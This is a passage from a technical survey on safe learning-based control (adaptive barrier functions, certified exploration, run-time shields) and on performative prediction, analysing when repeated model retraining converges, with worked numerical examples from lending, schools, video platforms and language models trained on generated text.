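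The method works without excitation, but it requires a measured state, a known parameter range and a known model structure in which the unknown forces act through the control channels. The safe set must also be wide enough that the plant and the model cannot be near opposite edges at the same time, because no single command could then move both inward.

Fisher and colleagues simulated a mass on a spring and damper whose desired path ran into a circular pillar and stopped inside it. Opposite edges of the safe set were at least 2.00 apart by their measure, and the gap between plant and model could not exceed 1.41, so the set was wide enough for the error-based buffer. The methods of Taylor and Ames and of Lopez and colleagues both kept the mass away from the pillar, at a distance that depended on how uncertain the spring and damper were. The error-based buffer let the mass come closer. Set-membership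 identification made the 2020 method much less cautious, but the mass still followed the path better with the buffer.

A second controller by Fisher and colleagues also handles an unknown mass and has no width requirement. It uses an ordinary filter far from the edge, a worst-case filter near it and a blend in between. At 100 updates per second, its action chattered as the tracking error became small, but shorter time steps or set-membership identification eliminated the chatter. Neither controller accounts for actuator limits.

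*Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (Kamaldar, 2026) combines the cautious update with one that corrects prediction errors. Its energy function includes −ln(h/(1 + h)), which becomes infinite at the edge of the safe set. The update has a barrier term proportional to 1/(h(1 + h)), a stability term, and a term that reduces the error in the predicted x′. The barrier term is about 18 times as strong at h = 0.1 as at h = 1, so the estimate becomes cautious quickly when the system is close to the edge.

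The safety proof shows that the energy can rise only at a finite rate, so it can't become infinite in finite time and h stays positive. This holds without excitation and for any bounded error in the measured x′. But h could still be extremely small. Under stronger conditions, a second theorem gives a minimum margin of e^(−s)/(1 − e^(−s)), where s is an upper bound on the energy. For s = 5 this is only 0.007, which a small disturbance could exceed.

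In the example plant, the barrier term pushes θ̂ up and the prediction term pulls it back toward θ. If the stability term is negligible and the prediction term has a weight of 100, the two balance when x is 1.90, whatever the value of θ. Kamaldar simulated a car, a robot avoiding obstacles and a drone flying through a narrow gate in an unknown crosswind. The car stayed safe even though its speed was nearly constant and its parameter estimates did not converge. The robot also stayed safe, and its curved path made its estimates converge.

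The table compares the methods on the example plant, where the true θ is 1 and the controller always pushes upward. Unless stated otherwise, the designer knows only that θ is between 0.5 and 2.

| Filter | Where x settles (limit 2) |
|---|---|
| Worst case, θ at most 2 | 1.00 |
| Worst case, θ at most 1.1 | 1.82 |
| Taylor and Ames, strict condition | 0 |
| Taylor and Ames, zone of width 0.1 | about 1.9, with chatter |
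| Lopez and colleagues, γ = 10 | 0.94 |
| Lopez and colleagues, γ = 10, θ narrowed to 0.9–1.1 | 1.82 |
| Fisher and colleagues, error-based buffer | 2 minus the chosen tolerance |
| Kamaldar, prediction weight 100 | 1.90 |

Here, the method of Lopez and Slotine gives the same result as that of Lopez and colleagues, because the safe set does not depend on θ. The ranking could change in a plant with more parameters, where a constant state provides too little excitation to identify them all. The error-based buffer should be less sensitive to the lack of excitation, because it does not rely on identification.

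All five methods assume that the plant's unknown part is a sum of known functions with constant, unknown coefficients. They also need a bound on those coefficients or on the initial error in estimating them. None of them needs excitation for safety itself.

### Exploring from a certified region

A barrier filter starts from a safe set that the designer specifies, whereas safe exploration starts from a small region that the designer can certify and enlarges it as the model improves. This region lies inside the fixed point's basin, which control engineers call its region of attraction. A Lyapunov function V certifies the region if V falls throughout it for every model consistent with the data.

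Suppose a controlled plant follows x′ = −x + θx³, where the designer knows only that θ is between 0 and 1. With V = x², V falls whenever x² is below 1/θ, so the region certified at the start is |x| < 1. Let the true θ be 0.1, and let the designer trust measurements of x′ only to within 0.1. If a reading at x = 0.9 happens to be exact, the designer can conclude that θ is at most about 0.24, which extends the region to |x| < 2.05. An exact reading at x = 2 then extends it to |x| < 2.98, close to the true limit of 3.16. The learner should measure near the edge of the certified region, where the unknown term is largest, without ever crossing it.

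Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017) developed this approach for reinforcement learning in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*. Their model is a Gaussian process, which gives a range of plausible dynamics at each state. The algorithm checks that V falls under all of these dynamics at each point on a grid, then uses a limit on how fast the functions vary to extend the result to the states between grid points. In simulation, the algorithm improved a neural network policy for balancing a pendulum without letting it fall. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method is hard to scale.

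The guarantee also depends on whether the plausible range contains the plant's true dynamics. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) criticise methods based on Gaussian processes for lacking end-to-end guarantees under assumptions that engineers can easily check. The criticism seems fair, since someone has to assume how smooth the unknown dynamics are before the data can show it.

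### Run-time shields

A shield monitors the actions of an untrusted controller and replaces those that it cannot prove safe. A barrier filter is one kind of shield. Other shields use a set of permitted actions that engineers have verified in advance and a fallback action.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a train that has to stop before a point e on the track. From speed v, a train that brakes at rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b). The controller chooses an action at most T seconds apart, with maximum acceleration A and braking rate B. The shield permits acceleration only if

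x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

The first three terms give the train's position after one more cycle of full acceleration, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. At 20 metres per second, with A and B equal to 1 metre per second squared and T equal to 1 second, the train can accelerate only if it is at least 241 metres from e; otherwise the shield makes it brake.

In the adaptive version, the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. The guaranteed braking rate is B times the lower bound on θ, minus the upper bound on φ. With bounds of 0.6 and 0.1, the shield must reserve 400 metres for braking from 20 metres per second. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.9 and 0, 222 metres is enough.

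Engineers prove the shield safe once, before deployment, with the bounds left as symbols, and the system fills in their values as it runs. Feng and colleagues require that a tighter bound can only enlarge the set of states the shield classifies as safe. Otherwise, tightening a bound could cause the shield to classify the train's current state as unsafe just after permitting it.

The bounds come from noisy measurements. Dividing the difference between two measured accelerations by the difference between their commands gives an estimate of θ, and the system combines estimates from many such pairs. Because noise can skew even a large sample, the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. Engineers write the rules for computing bounds in a special language and prove each rule sound. A learned policy can decide how to apply these rules, and so how to allocate the permitted probability of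 error.

The framework also handles an unknown function, such as the slope of the track at each position. If the slope's effect cannot change by more than k per metre, adding k times the distance to a bound measured at one place gives a valid bound elsewhere. With k = 0.0005, a bound of 0.05 becomes 0.15 at a point 200 metres away. The shield accounts for this loosening in advance when it checks whether the train can accelerate.

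Engineers need to recheck such a shield if the system changes. Suppose the shield has learned that θ is at least 0.9, and wear then reduces the true value to 0.7. The shield treats θ as constant, so its bounds can only tighten, and it still allows 222 metres for braking although the train now needs 286. The train would pass the stopping point at about 9 metres per second. If engineers know how fast the brakes can wear, they can let the bound loosen over time, as the slope bound does over distance. If they don't, they need to reset and relearn the bounds after maintenance or a change of equipment.

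Changing only the learning controller does not require a new safety proof, because the shield checks every action regardless of how the controller chose it. However, the shield changes the data that the controller learns from. If the controller proposes acceleration and the shield brakes instead, the next state reflects the braking. The learner should therefore record the action that the system applied, or it will attribute the effects of braking to acceleration.

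### When the error bound or the safe set is wrong

All these guarantees depend on a bound on the model's error, and data can make a false bound look more certain. In the earlier example, x′ = θx + u with θ = 1, a temporary disturbance of −0.5 that the model omits could be acting when the system takes a reading at x = 1. θ then appears to be 0.5, and set-membership identification with a tolerance of 0.1 narrows its range to 0.5–0.6, which excludes the true value. After the disturbance ends, the filter allows x to still be rising at a rate of 0.8 when it reaches the limit of 2.

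The next clean reading at x = 1 gives a range of 0.9–1.1, which doesn't overlap with 0.5–0.6, so the assumed structure or tolerance must be wrong. The controller should then return to its widest range or to a verified fallback, though x may already have crossed the limit. A wider tolerance reduces this risk, but learning then relaxes the filter more slowly.

The methods also need a safe set that can be written as a function of measurable quantities. This is straightforward for an aircraft's pitch rate or a train's position, but much harder for the bank in the lending example. The bank could cap its default rate at 5 per cent, but a model could meet that limit by refusing nearly everyone in a poor neighbourhood. To prevent this, the bank would also have to express fair access as a measurable limit and know how its lending decisions affect that access.

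## Testing whether repeated retraining settles

Engineers can usually write approximate equations for a motor or an aircraft, but the bank in the lending example has none for its borrowers and can observe their response to a new model only after deploying it. Performative prediction does not require a full set of equations. If an analyst can put an upper bound on how much the data change when the model changes, a theorem gives a condition under which repeated retraining is guaranteed to settle.

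### The distribution map and its sensitivity

The distribution map D(θ) gives the data distribution that a deployed model produces. Each data point z usually combines a person's features, such as income, with an outcome, such as defaulting on a loan. Deployment may change the features, the outcomes or both.

Perdomo and colleagues describe the strength of the response by the map's sensitivity. The map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and φ,

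W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖.

W is the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of earth, W is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the share of earth moved times the distance it travels. A new model moves the distribution by 0.3 if it raises everyone's outcome by 0.3, or if it raises a third of the outcomes by 0.9 and leaves the rest unchanged. If ε is zero, the model has no effect on the data, which is the usual assumption in machine learning.

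The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θ).

A performatively stable model θₚₛ is the best fit to the data from D(θₚₛ), though it does not necessarily have the lowest performative risk. Retraining on those data returns θₚₛ, so it is a fixed point of retraining. The name can mislead readers from control theory, because the fixed point may be unstable, in which case retraining moves away from it after even a tiny disturbance.

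### The convergence theorem

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues makes two assumptions about the loss. It must be γ-strongly convex, which means that its slope in θ rises by at least γ per unit of distance. It must also be β-smooth, so that moving a data point by one unit changes that slope by at most β. If εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one performatively stable model, and retraining converges to it geometrically from any start:

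‖θ(t) − θₚₛ‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^t ‖θ(0) − θₚₛ‖.

To prove this, let G(θ) be the model that retraining produces from the data under θ, and compare two deployed models, θ and φ. At G(φ), the average slope of the loss over D(φ) is zero, because G(φ) fits those data best. Over D(θ) the slope at the same point is at most εβ‖θ − φ‖, since the data differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖ and each unit of difference changes the slope by at most β. Strong convexity makes the slope over D(θ) at least γ times the distance from the best fit there, which is G(θ). Therefore

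γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖.

Retraining thus multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. When εβ/γ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to the same single fixed point from any starting model.

This is a small-gain argument. The environment moves by at most ε per unit of change in the model, and the best-fitting model moves by at most β/γ per unit of change in the data, so the size of the loop gain is at most εβ/γ. Changing units doesn't affect this limit, because doubling the scale of the parameters halves ε but doubles β/γ.

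Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to settle if any one assumption fails. In their example without strong convexity, the loss is βyθ, θ lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome y always equals ε times the deployed θ. If the deployed θ is positive, then y is positive and the best fit is −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, so the best fit becomes 1. The model alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. The smoothness assumption rules out losses whose slope changes sharply when the data change slightly. The sensitivity assumption rules out sudden jumps in the data, which *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* describes as common when institutions act on whether a prediction passes a threshold.

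### A model that predicts a mean

Suppose that a model predicts the mean outcome as θ, chosen to minimise the squared loss (z − θ)²/2, and that the outcomes z have mean 1 + εθ. Here γ and β are both 1, so the condition is that the sensitivity, |ε|, is below 1. Each retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. The table starts from θ = 0 and includes negative values of ε, which represent self-defeating predictions.

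| Coefficient of θ | First four retrained models | Fixed point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 | 2 | settles |
| 0.9 | 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44 | 10 | settles slowly |
| 1.5 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.13 | −2 | runs away |
| −1.5 | 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.63 | 0.4 | growing oscillation |

If the remaining distance is multiplied by 0.5 each round, it falls below 1 per cent of its starting value after 7 rounds. At 0.9 it takes 44 rounds, which would be eleven years for a lender that retrains once a quarter.

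Every model in the table fits its training data perfectly, including those that diverge, so a test on held-out data from the same round would not detect the divergence. The error appears only after deployment. With a coefficient of 1.5, for example, the bank deploys a prediction of 2.5 and then observes a mean of 4.75. If this gap between predicted and observed outcomes grows from round to round, retraining is diverging.

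*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) suggests checking for performative stability by collecting data under the current model, refitting, and seeing whether the refitted model does any better. This check can identify a fixed point, but it doesn't show whether that point attracts nearby models, which an analyst also needs to know. With a coefficient of 1.5, the model θ = −2 passes, but an initial error of 0.01 would grow to more than 1 after 12 retrainings.

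### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated lender. They took 18,357 records from a public credit dataset on the data-science site Kaggle, of which 45 per cent were defaults, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Applicants could alter three of the ten features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real-estate loans they held. Each applicant weighed a lower predicted risk against a cost that grew with the square of the change, which leads to the response

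x′ = x − εθ

for those three features. Whether the applicant defaulted did not change.

The penalty makes γ about 0.054, and β is at least 2, so the theorem requires ε to be below about 0.027. Of the values that Perdomo and colleagues tried for full retraining, only 0.01 met this condition. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large. In a version with only two features, both open to manipulation, a large ε made the model oscillate. They also tried repeated gradient descent, which takes one gradient step per round instead of refitting the model completely. It also converged at small values of ε, although none of these met the stricter condition under which they had proved that it converges.

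The theorem's limit was very cautious. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) ran the simulator at ε = 100, about 10,000 times the limit, and retraining still converged, giving them the stable model they used for comparison. The features have a standard deviation of 1, so a coefficient of 0.1 makes applicants shift a feature by 0.001 standard deviations at ε = 0.01 and by 10 at ε = 100. In this simulation, the proof covers only applicants who barely respond, and exceeding the limit is weak evidence that retraining will diverge.

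The simulation uses real records but computes the applicants' response to the model with a formula. Whether each applicant defaults stays fixed, so the simulation represents applicants who game the model but leaves out the bank's other problem, which is that high interest rates can cause the defaults the model predicted.

### Retraining on limited samples

The theorem assumes each refit uses the whole distribution. Perdomo and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples, in which the model comes within a small distance of the stable model and stays there. This version requires ε to be below half the usual limit, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. With ten features and one outcome, halving that distance multiplies the required sample by about 2,000.

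Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoid this growth by using stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model from one data point at a time. Their "greedy deploy" method releases the model after every update. Under the theorem's condition and a limit on the noise, the average squared distance to the stable model falls in proportion to 1/k after k deployments, the same rate as for data that don't react to the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the model still converges because the current data distort the slope by at most εβ times the distance to the stable model, while the undistorted slope is at least γ times that distance. If εβ is below γ, the distortion can't reverse the direction of the average update.

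The data's response to the model weakens the update, because the effective curvature is γ − εβ instead of γ. In the mean-prediction example with ε = 0.9, only a tenth of the usual pull toward the fixed point remains. The step sizes that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use compensate for this, but an analyst has to know ε to set them. With ordinary steps of 1/k, the average distance from the fixed point in this example would shrink only as k^(−0.1), so reducing it tenfold would take about ten billion updates. Meanwhile, the steps would become so small that the model would look settled.

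"Lazy deploy" makes many updates before each release, and the number of data points between releases grows as k^α, where the designer chooses α. Each round therefore approximates full retraining more closely than the last. To bring the average squared distance down to δ, greedy deploy needs on the order of 1/δ samples and 1/δ deployments. Lazy deploy needs on the order of 1/δ^(1/α) deployments and slightly more than 1/δ^((α+1)/α) samples. Ignoring constants, reaching δ = 0.01 takes 100 samples and 100 deployments with greedy deploy, and 1,000 samples but only 10 deployments with lazy deploy at α = 2. In simulations, greedy deploy did better when the response was weak and lazy deploy did better when it was strong.

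Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also show that γ/β is a sharp limit for gradient descent on the whole distribution. Below it, gradient descent always converges with a suitable step size. At or above it, there are problems on which gradient descent fails to converge for any choice of step sizes. As in the two-variable example of the first section, smaller steps can prevent a growing oscillation but not growth in one direction. With a coefficient of −1.5, the oscillation stops growing if each step goes less than 0.8 of the way to the refit, but with 1.5 no step size helps.

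Sampling errors also carry over from one round to the next. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, derive confidence intervals that include the errors from all earlier rounds. In the mean-prediction example, the carried-over errors eventually raise the variance by a factor of 1/(1 − ε²). At ε = 0.9, the standard error is about 2.3 times what an analyst would calculate from the latest sample alone. The intervals are for the model that unlimited data would have produced in that round, which may still be far from the stable model.

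### Using data from earlier rounds

The general rate for full retraining cannot be improved by better analysis. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) construct a case that meets the theorem's assumptions and in which the distance shrinks no faster than (εβ/γ)^t. For methods that combine the latest data with data from earlier rounds, they give a lower bound of (εβ/2γ)^t, so no such method can guarantee more than halving the factor. If the factor is 0.8, full retraining takes 21 rounds to remove 99 per cent of the initial distance, and the bound does not rule out doing this in 6 rounds with earlier data.

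Khorsandi and colleagues also report that training on an equal mix of the last two datasets extends guaranteed convergence to a factor of about 1.155. This factor does not apply to εβ/γ, because the result measures sensitivity by chi-squared divergence, which compares probabilities instead of distances. In the mean-prediction example with a coefficient of −1.1, ordinary retraining diverges, but averaging the last two datasets shrinks the distance to the fixed point by about a quarter per round. The result seems too strong for self-reinforcing feedback, however. With a coefficient of +1.1, no weighted average of past datasets can make retraining converge, because if every past model lies above the fixed point, the next will be further above it than the closest past model. Even at a coefficient of 0.5, averaging two datasets slows convergence, leaving about 64 per cent of the distance each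 round instead of 50.

In a simulation with credit data, rejected applicants redrew some of their features at random. Using two datasets instead of one nearly halved the change in loss that followed each deployment. Lengthening the history further brought smaller and smaller gains, while memory and computing time grew in proportion to its length.

Other work relaxes the assumptions about the model. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Li and Wai dropped convexity and proved convergence to models where the average slope is small, though such a model may not be the best fit to its data. Mofakhami and colleagues measured sensitivity by changes in the model's predictions and required convexity only in those predictions. This suits neural networks better because networks with different weights can make identical predictions. Narang and colleagues extended the convergence results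 to several institutions whose models affect one another's data.

### Estimating the sensitivity

An analyst can calculate γ and β from the loss and the range of the data, but ε depends on how people behave. Because ε is a worst case over all pairs of models, comparing the data from two deployed models gives only a lower bound, ε ≥ W(D(θ), D(φ))/‖θ − φ‖. However many pairs the analyst compares, an untried model could provoke a stronger response, so an upper bound requires an assumption about the shape of D, the map from models to data distributions.

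With such an assumption, an analyst can measure the feedback from successive models. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the average outcome for each kind of person is a fixed part plus a constant multiple of the prediction. Dividing one change in the model by the previous change then gives that multiple. In the mean-prediction example, the models 0, 1 and 1.5 give 0.5/1 = 0.5, so the analyst can calculate the fixed point, 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, without waiting for convergence. The models 0, 1 and 2.5 give 1.5, so the analyst can tell after two retrainings that the predictions will run away. If the learner penalises large predictions, the analyst has to correct the ratio by a known factor. The method works even if deployment changes how common each kind of person is, provided that none disappears and the model is flexible enough to fit each kind separately.

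Hardt notes that the ratio no longer measures the feedback alone if the environment also changes for other reasons. Suppose the true coefficient is 1.2, but an economic upturn lowers the fixed part of the outcome from 1 to 0.5 between the two retrainings. The models are then 0, 1 and 1.7, so the ratio of successive changes is 0.7 and the process appears to be converging when it will actually diverge. Noise causes a similar problem near a fixed point, because the real changes there are small. Adaptive regulators have the same difficulty, since a well-controlled system varies too little for them to learn from. If each parameter can affect the others through the population, estimating the feedback for a model with ten parameters requires at least eleven retrainings.

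The bank could remove the effect of outside changes by randomly assigning applicants to one of two models used at the same time, so that an upturn affects both groups equally. In the mean-prediction example, the difference in average outcomes divided by the difference in θ estimates the coefficient. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and the models' θ values differ by 0.1, estimating the coefficient with a standard error of 0.1 requires 20,000 people in each group. If the θ values differ by 1, 200 people per group are enough, but such a large difference in treatment may be unfair or illegal in lending.

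Randomisation also assumes that one group's model does not affect the other group. Drivers who receive different travel-time predictions still share roads, so a comparison between them would miss part of the response. In lending, the bank may have to wait years for applicants to adapt and defaults to appear. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* adds that collecting such data can be expensive or unethical, and its authors know of no work that has recorded a distribution map from real deployments.

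Records from a single deployed model are a poor substitute, because that model always gives the same prediction to people with the same features. If everyone with a certain credit history paid a high interest rate, the records cannot show how many would have defaulted at a low one. Small random changes to the rates would make that comparison possible.

Existing causal studies sometimes measure part of the response. *Performative Power* (2022) uses a study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who found that moving an advert from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per impression, an increase of 21 per cent over the second position's average. This is evidence of substantial influence, but to estimate ε an analyst would also have to know how much a change in the model's parameters alters the order of the adverts.

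The remaining option is to fit a formula for the distribution map to the available data. This introduces sampling error, and a further error if the true response does not follow the formula. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (2024) treats the second error as inevitable and chooses the model that performs best in the worst case among maps close to the fitted one. *Parameter-Free Algorithms for Performative Regret Minimization under Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024) offers methods that run without knowing ε in advance. Their performance guarantees still depend on ε, and they do not provide the value that a convergence proof requires.

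## Handling strong influence and slow responses

The convergence theorem for retraining requires the factor εβ/γ, written ρ from here on, to be below 1. When ρ is 1 or more, or when the data jump as the model changes, retraining may still converge, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. A stable model may not even exist.

### A population with no stable model

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the model is a single prediction θ between 0 and 1 and the loss is the squared error. The outcome is 1 if θ is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A school could produce this pattern if it helped students graduate only when it predicted they would probably fail. If the school deploys 0, it observes 1, so the best fit is 1. If it then deploys 1, it observes 0, and the best fit is 0 again. Retraining on the latest data therefore makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

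No stable model exists, because refitting changes every θ up to 1/2 to 1 and every θ above 1/2 to 0. The school does best by predicting 1/2, which has a loss of 1/4. The models that alternate between 0 and 1 have a loss of 1 in every round.

Public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites research on Wisconsin schools as evidence that the likelihood of graduation jumps at that threshold. The size of the jump in Wisconsin is uncertain, so the research is better evidence that such jumps can happen than that they are large.

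The population can also change gradually even when individual students' chances of graduating jump. Suppose 2 per cent of students have predictions within 0.01 above the cutoff, and help raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points. If a new model lowers every prediction by 0.01, another 2 per cent of students get help, and the graduation rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. The distribution map jumps when many people have exactly the same prediction, as everyone does in the example.

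### The difficulty of finding a stable model

If the loss is convex, the data change continuously with the model, and the parameters stay within fixed bounds, a stable model exists however strong the influence. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one is PPAD-complete once ρ can exceed 1.

PPAD is a class of problems in which a mathematical argument guarantees that a solution exists but gives no efficient way to find it. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class and an efficient method for it would solve every other problem in the class efficiently. Nobody knows of such a method, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

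The proof uses a model that predicts a mean, with θ now a list of d numbers and the mean outcome equal to g(θ). Refitting returns g(θ), so a stable model is a fixed point of g. Anagnostides and colleagues take a function T whose fixed points are hard to find and set

g(θ) = (1 − w)θ + wT(θ).

For any positive w, g has the same fixed points as T. A small w brings ρ close to 1, but g then barely moves θ anywhere, so the analyst has to find the fixed point more accurately. With a tolerance of 0.001 in the paper's measure, the problem is already hard when ρ can be as large as about 1.07, even with a quadratic loss and a linear response. Efficient methods still exist when ρ is much closer to 1.

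Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a limit that requires no assumption about PPAD. If a method learns about the population only by deploying models and refitting them, the number of refits it needs grows exponentially with d in the worst case.

These are worst-case results. The hardness result rules out an efficient method that works for every problem, but some problems with strong influence are easy, and a particular lender's problem may be manageable. With a single bounded parameter and a continuous response, the analyst can deploy the midpoint of the range, check whether the refitted value is higher or lower, and keep the half of the range on that side. Ten deployments narrow the range by a factor of about 1,000. If the response is linear and the parameters have no bounds, the analyst can find the stable model by solving a set of linear equations.

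### Mixing several models

An institution can avoid both difficulties by picking one of several models at random for each decision. The person then responds to that model's prediction. The mixture of models is stable to within a given tolerance if, on the data the mixture produces, no single model's average loss is lower than the mixture's by more than that tolerance.

Ordinary online learning algorithms find such mixtures. The proof in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* relies on regret, which compares an algorithm's total loss over T rounds with that of the best single model in hindsight:

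Regret(T) = Σ ℓ(z(t); θ(t)) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(z(t); θ).

A no-regret algorithm makes Regret(T)/T shrink to zero even if an opponent picks each data point after seeing the current model. If an institution runs such an algorithm and mixes the T models in equal shares, the mixture is stable to within Regret(T)/T, on average over the sampled data. This holds for every distribution map, including those with jumps.

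This follows from comparing the mixture with any single model θ′. The gap between them is the average over all rounds of the expected value of ℓ(z; θ(t)) − ℓ(z; θ′), with z drawn from D(θ(t)). The algorithm fixes θ(t) before z(t) arrives, so the difference in loss observed in that round is an unbiased estimate of the expected difference. The observed differences add up to at most Regret(T). The argument never compares the data from two different models, so it needs no limit on sensitivity.

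It does need a bounded loss and an algorithm with a proven regret bound, which usually means a convex loss and bounded parameters. Deep neural networks don't meet the convexity condition. For strongly convex losses, the regret of refitting to all the data so far grows as log T. For losses that are merely convex, the regret of gradient descent with shrinking steps grows as √T.

In the threshold example, refitting to all the data means predicting the average outcome so far. Starting from 0, the models are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching 1/2. The regret per round is about 0.19 after 10 rounds and 0.025 after 100. Retraining on only the latest data has a regret of 3/4 per round however long it runs, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for it.

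The theorem doesn't guarantee that the last model or the outcomes settle. In the example the predictions converge, but the outcome still alternates between 1 and 0, so some students keep failing to graduate. The theorem also doesn't bound the harm done along the way. In the runaway case of the previous section, the mean outcome is 1 + 1.5θ. If θ is restricted to between 0 and 10, refitting to all past data from θ = 0 drives the prediction up to 10 in about 30 rounds, and the mean outcome is then 16. This state counts as stable because no permitted prediction fits better, even though the feedback has pushed the prediction to its upper limit.

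The number of deployments is a practical obstacle. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce it with an algorithm that repeatedly cuts away part of the space of possible solutions. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the algorithm needs d·log(1/tolerance) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. For ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.001, that is about 70 deployments, compared with a million for gradient descent on a convex loss. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when the tolerance is small. A lender that deploys one model per quarter would still need more than 17 years to make 70 deployments.

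Farina and Perdomo also show when a single model can replace the mixture. If ρ is at most 1 and the loss meets the conditions of the 2020 theorem, averaging the parameters of the mixture their algorithm finds gives one model that is stable to within the same tolerance. Averaging can fail when influence is stronger. In the threshold example, the average is about 1/2, but deploying exactly 1/2 always produces the outcome 1.

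### Retraining toward a stable signal

A single model can also converge under strong influence if part of the outcome does not depend on the model. Hardt calls this part the stable signal and illustrates it with a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so the prediction f raises the actual watch time. For each video, the average watch time is

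αf\* + βf,

where f\* is the stable signal, such as the video's quality, α is the strength of that signal, and β now stands for the strength of the feedback.

The platform refits f by minimising the squared error plus a penalty δf². If the average watch time is m, the slope of this objective is 2(f − m) + 2δf, which is zero at f = m/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore follows

next f = (αf\* + βf)/(1 + δ).

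The fixed point is αf\*/(1 + δ − β), and each round multiplies the prediction's distance from it by β/(1 + δ). With α = 0.1 and β = 3, the feedback coefficient is 30 times the signal coefficient. If δ = 6 and the predictions start at zero, the next three are 0.0143, 0.0204 and 0.0230 times f\*, and they converge to 0.025f\*. Without the penalty (δ = 0), they are 0.1, 0.4 and 1.3 times f\* and keep growing.

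The penalty makes retraining a contraction by adding curvature to the loss, as in the 2020 theorem. Hardt's new result is that the fixed point is a multiple of f\*, so the videos end up ranked by quality. But the platform predicts watch times of 0.025f\* there, while people watch for 0.175f\*, seven times as long. This is harmless if the platform only needs a ranking, but a bank that sets interest rates needs accurate predictions.

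A strong penalty lets an analyst measure dangerous feedback while the system remains stable. The platform can again calculate the feedback from the ratio of two successive changes, now multiplying by 1 + δ to correct for the penalty. In the example, the changes are 0.0143f\* and 0.0061f\*, so the ratio is 3/7, and multiplying by 1 + δ = 7 gives β = 3. The platform can also recover the signal αf\* by subtracting 3 times the starting model from 7 times the first retrained model, which gives 0.1f\*.

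Hardt uses the same quantities to calculate the stable model for the loss without the penalty, αf\*/(1 − β). In the example this model is −0.05f\*, which ranks the best videos last. It is also an unstable fixed point, so a platform should be wary of deploying it.

When only the ranking matters, the platform can drop the penalty and rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each refit. Hardt proves that for any positive β this process converges to the ranking by f\*, unless it starts from the exact opposite. Convergence can be slow. In the example, reducing the error in direction tenfold takes about 70 rounds at the guaranteed rate.

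All of this assumes that a signal independent of the model exists, and the ranking result also requires the feedback to be equally strong for every video. Suppose one video has a quality of 1 and a β of 3, and another has a quality of 0.8 and a β of 5, perhaps because its thumbnail is more tempting. With δ = 6, the predictions settle at 0.025 and 0.04, so the worse video ranks higher. Hardt allows for such differences and notes that the stable point may then no longer be a multiple of f\*. Anagnostides and colleagues warn more generally that a penalty strong enough to force convergence may eliminate the meaningful stable models.

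### Language models trained on their own output

A language model that learns from text written by earlier models is in a similar loop. Human text is the stable signal, and generated text is the feedback. Let P\* be the distribution of the next word in human text, P(t) the current model's distribution and s the share of generated text in the training data. If the data are unlimited and the fit is perfect, then

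P(t+1) = (1 − s)P\* + sP(t).

Each round multiplies the model's error by s. With 90 per cent generated text, 44 rounds remove 99 per cent of the error. Hardt shows that the error still goes to zero when the share of human text shrinks toward zero, as long as the shares over all rounds add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough, but shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on permanently leave half of the initial error.

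Keeping old data slows the correction. If each round adds one part human text and nine parts generated text and discards nothing, the error after t rounds falls only as t^(−0.1), so a tenfold reduction takes about ten billion rounds. The slowdown matters only if the original pool was inaccurate, since otherwise there is no error to correct.

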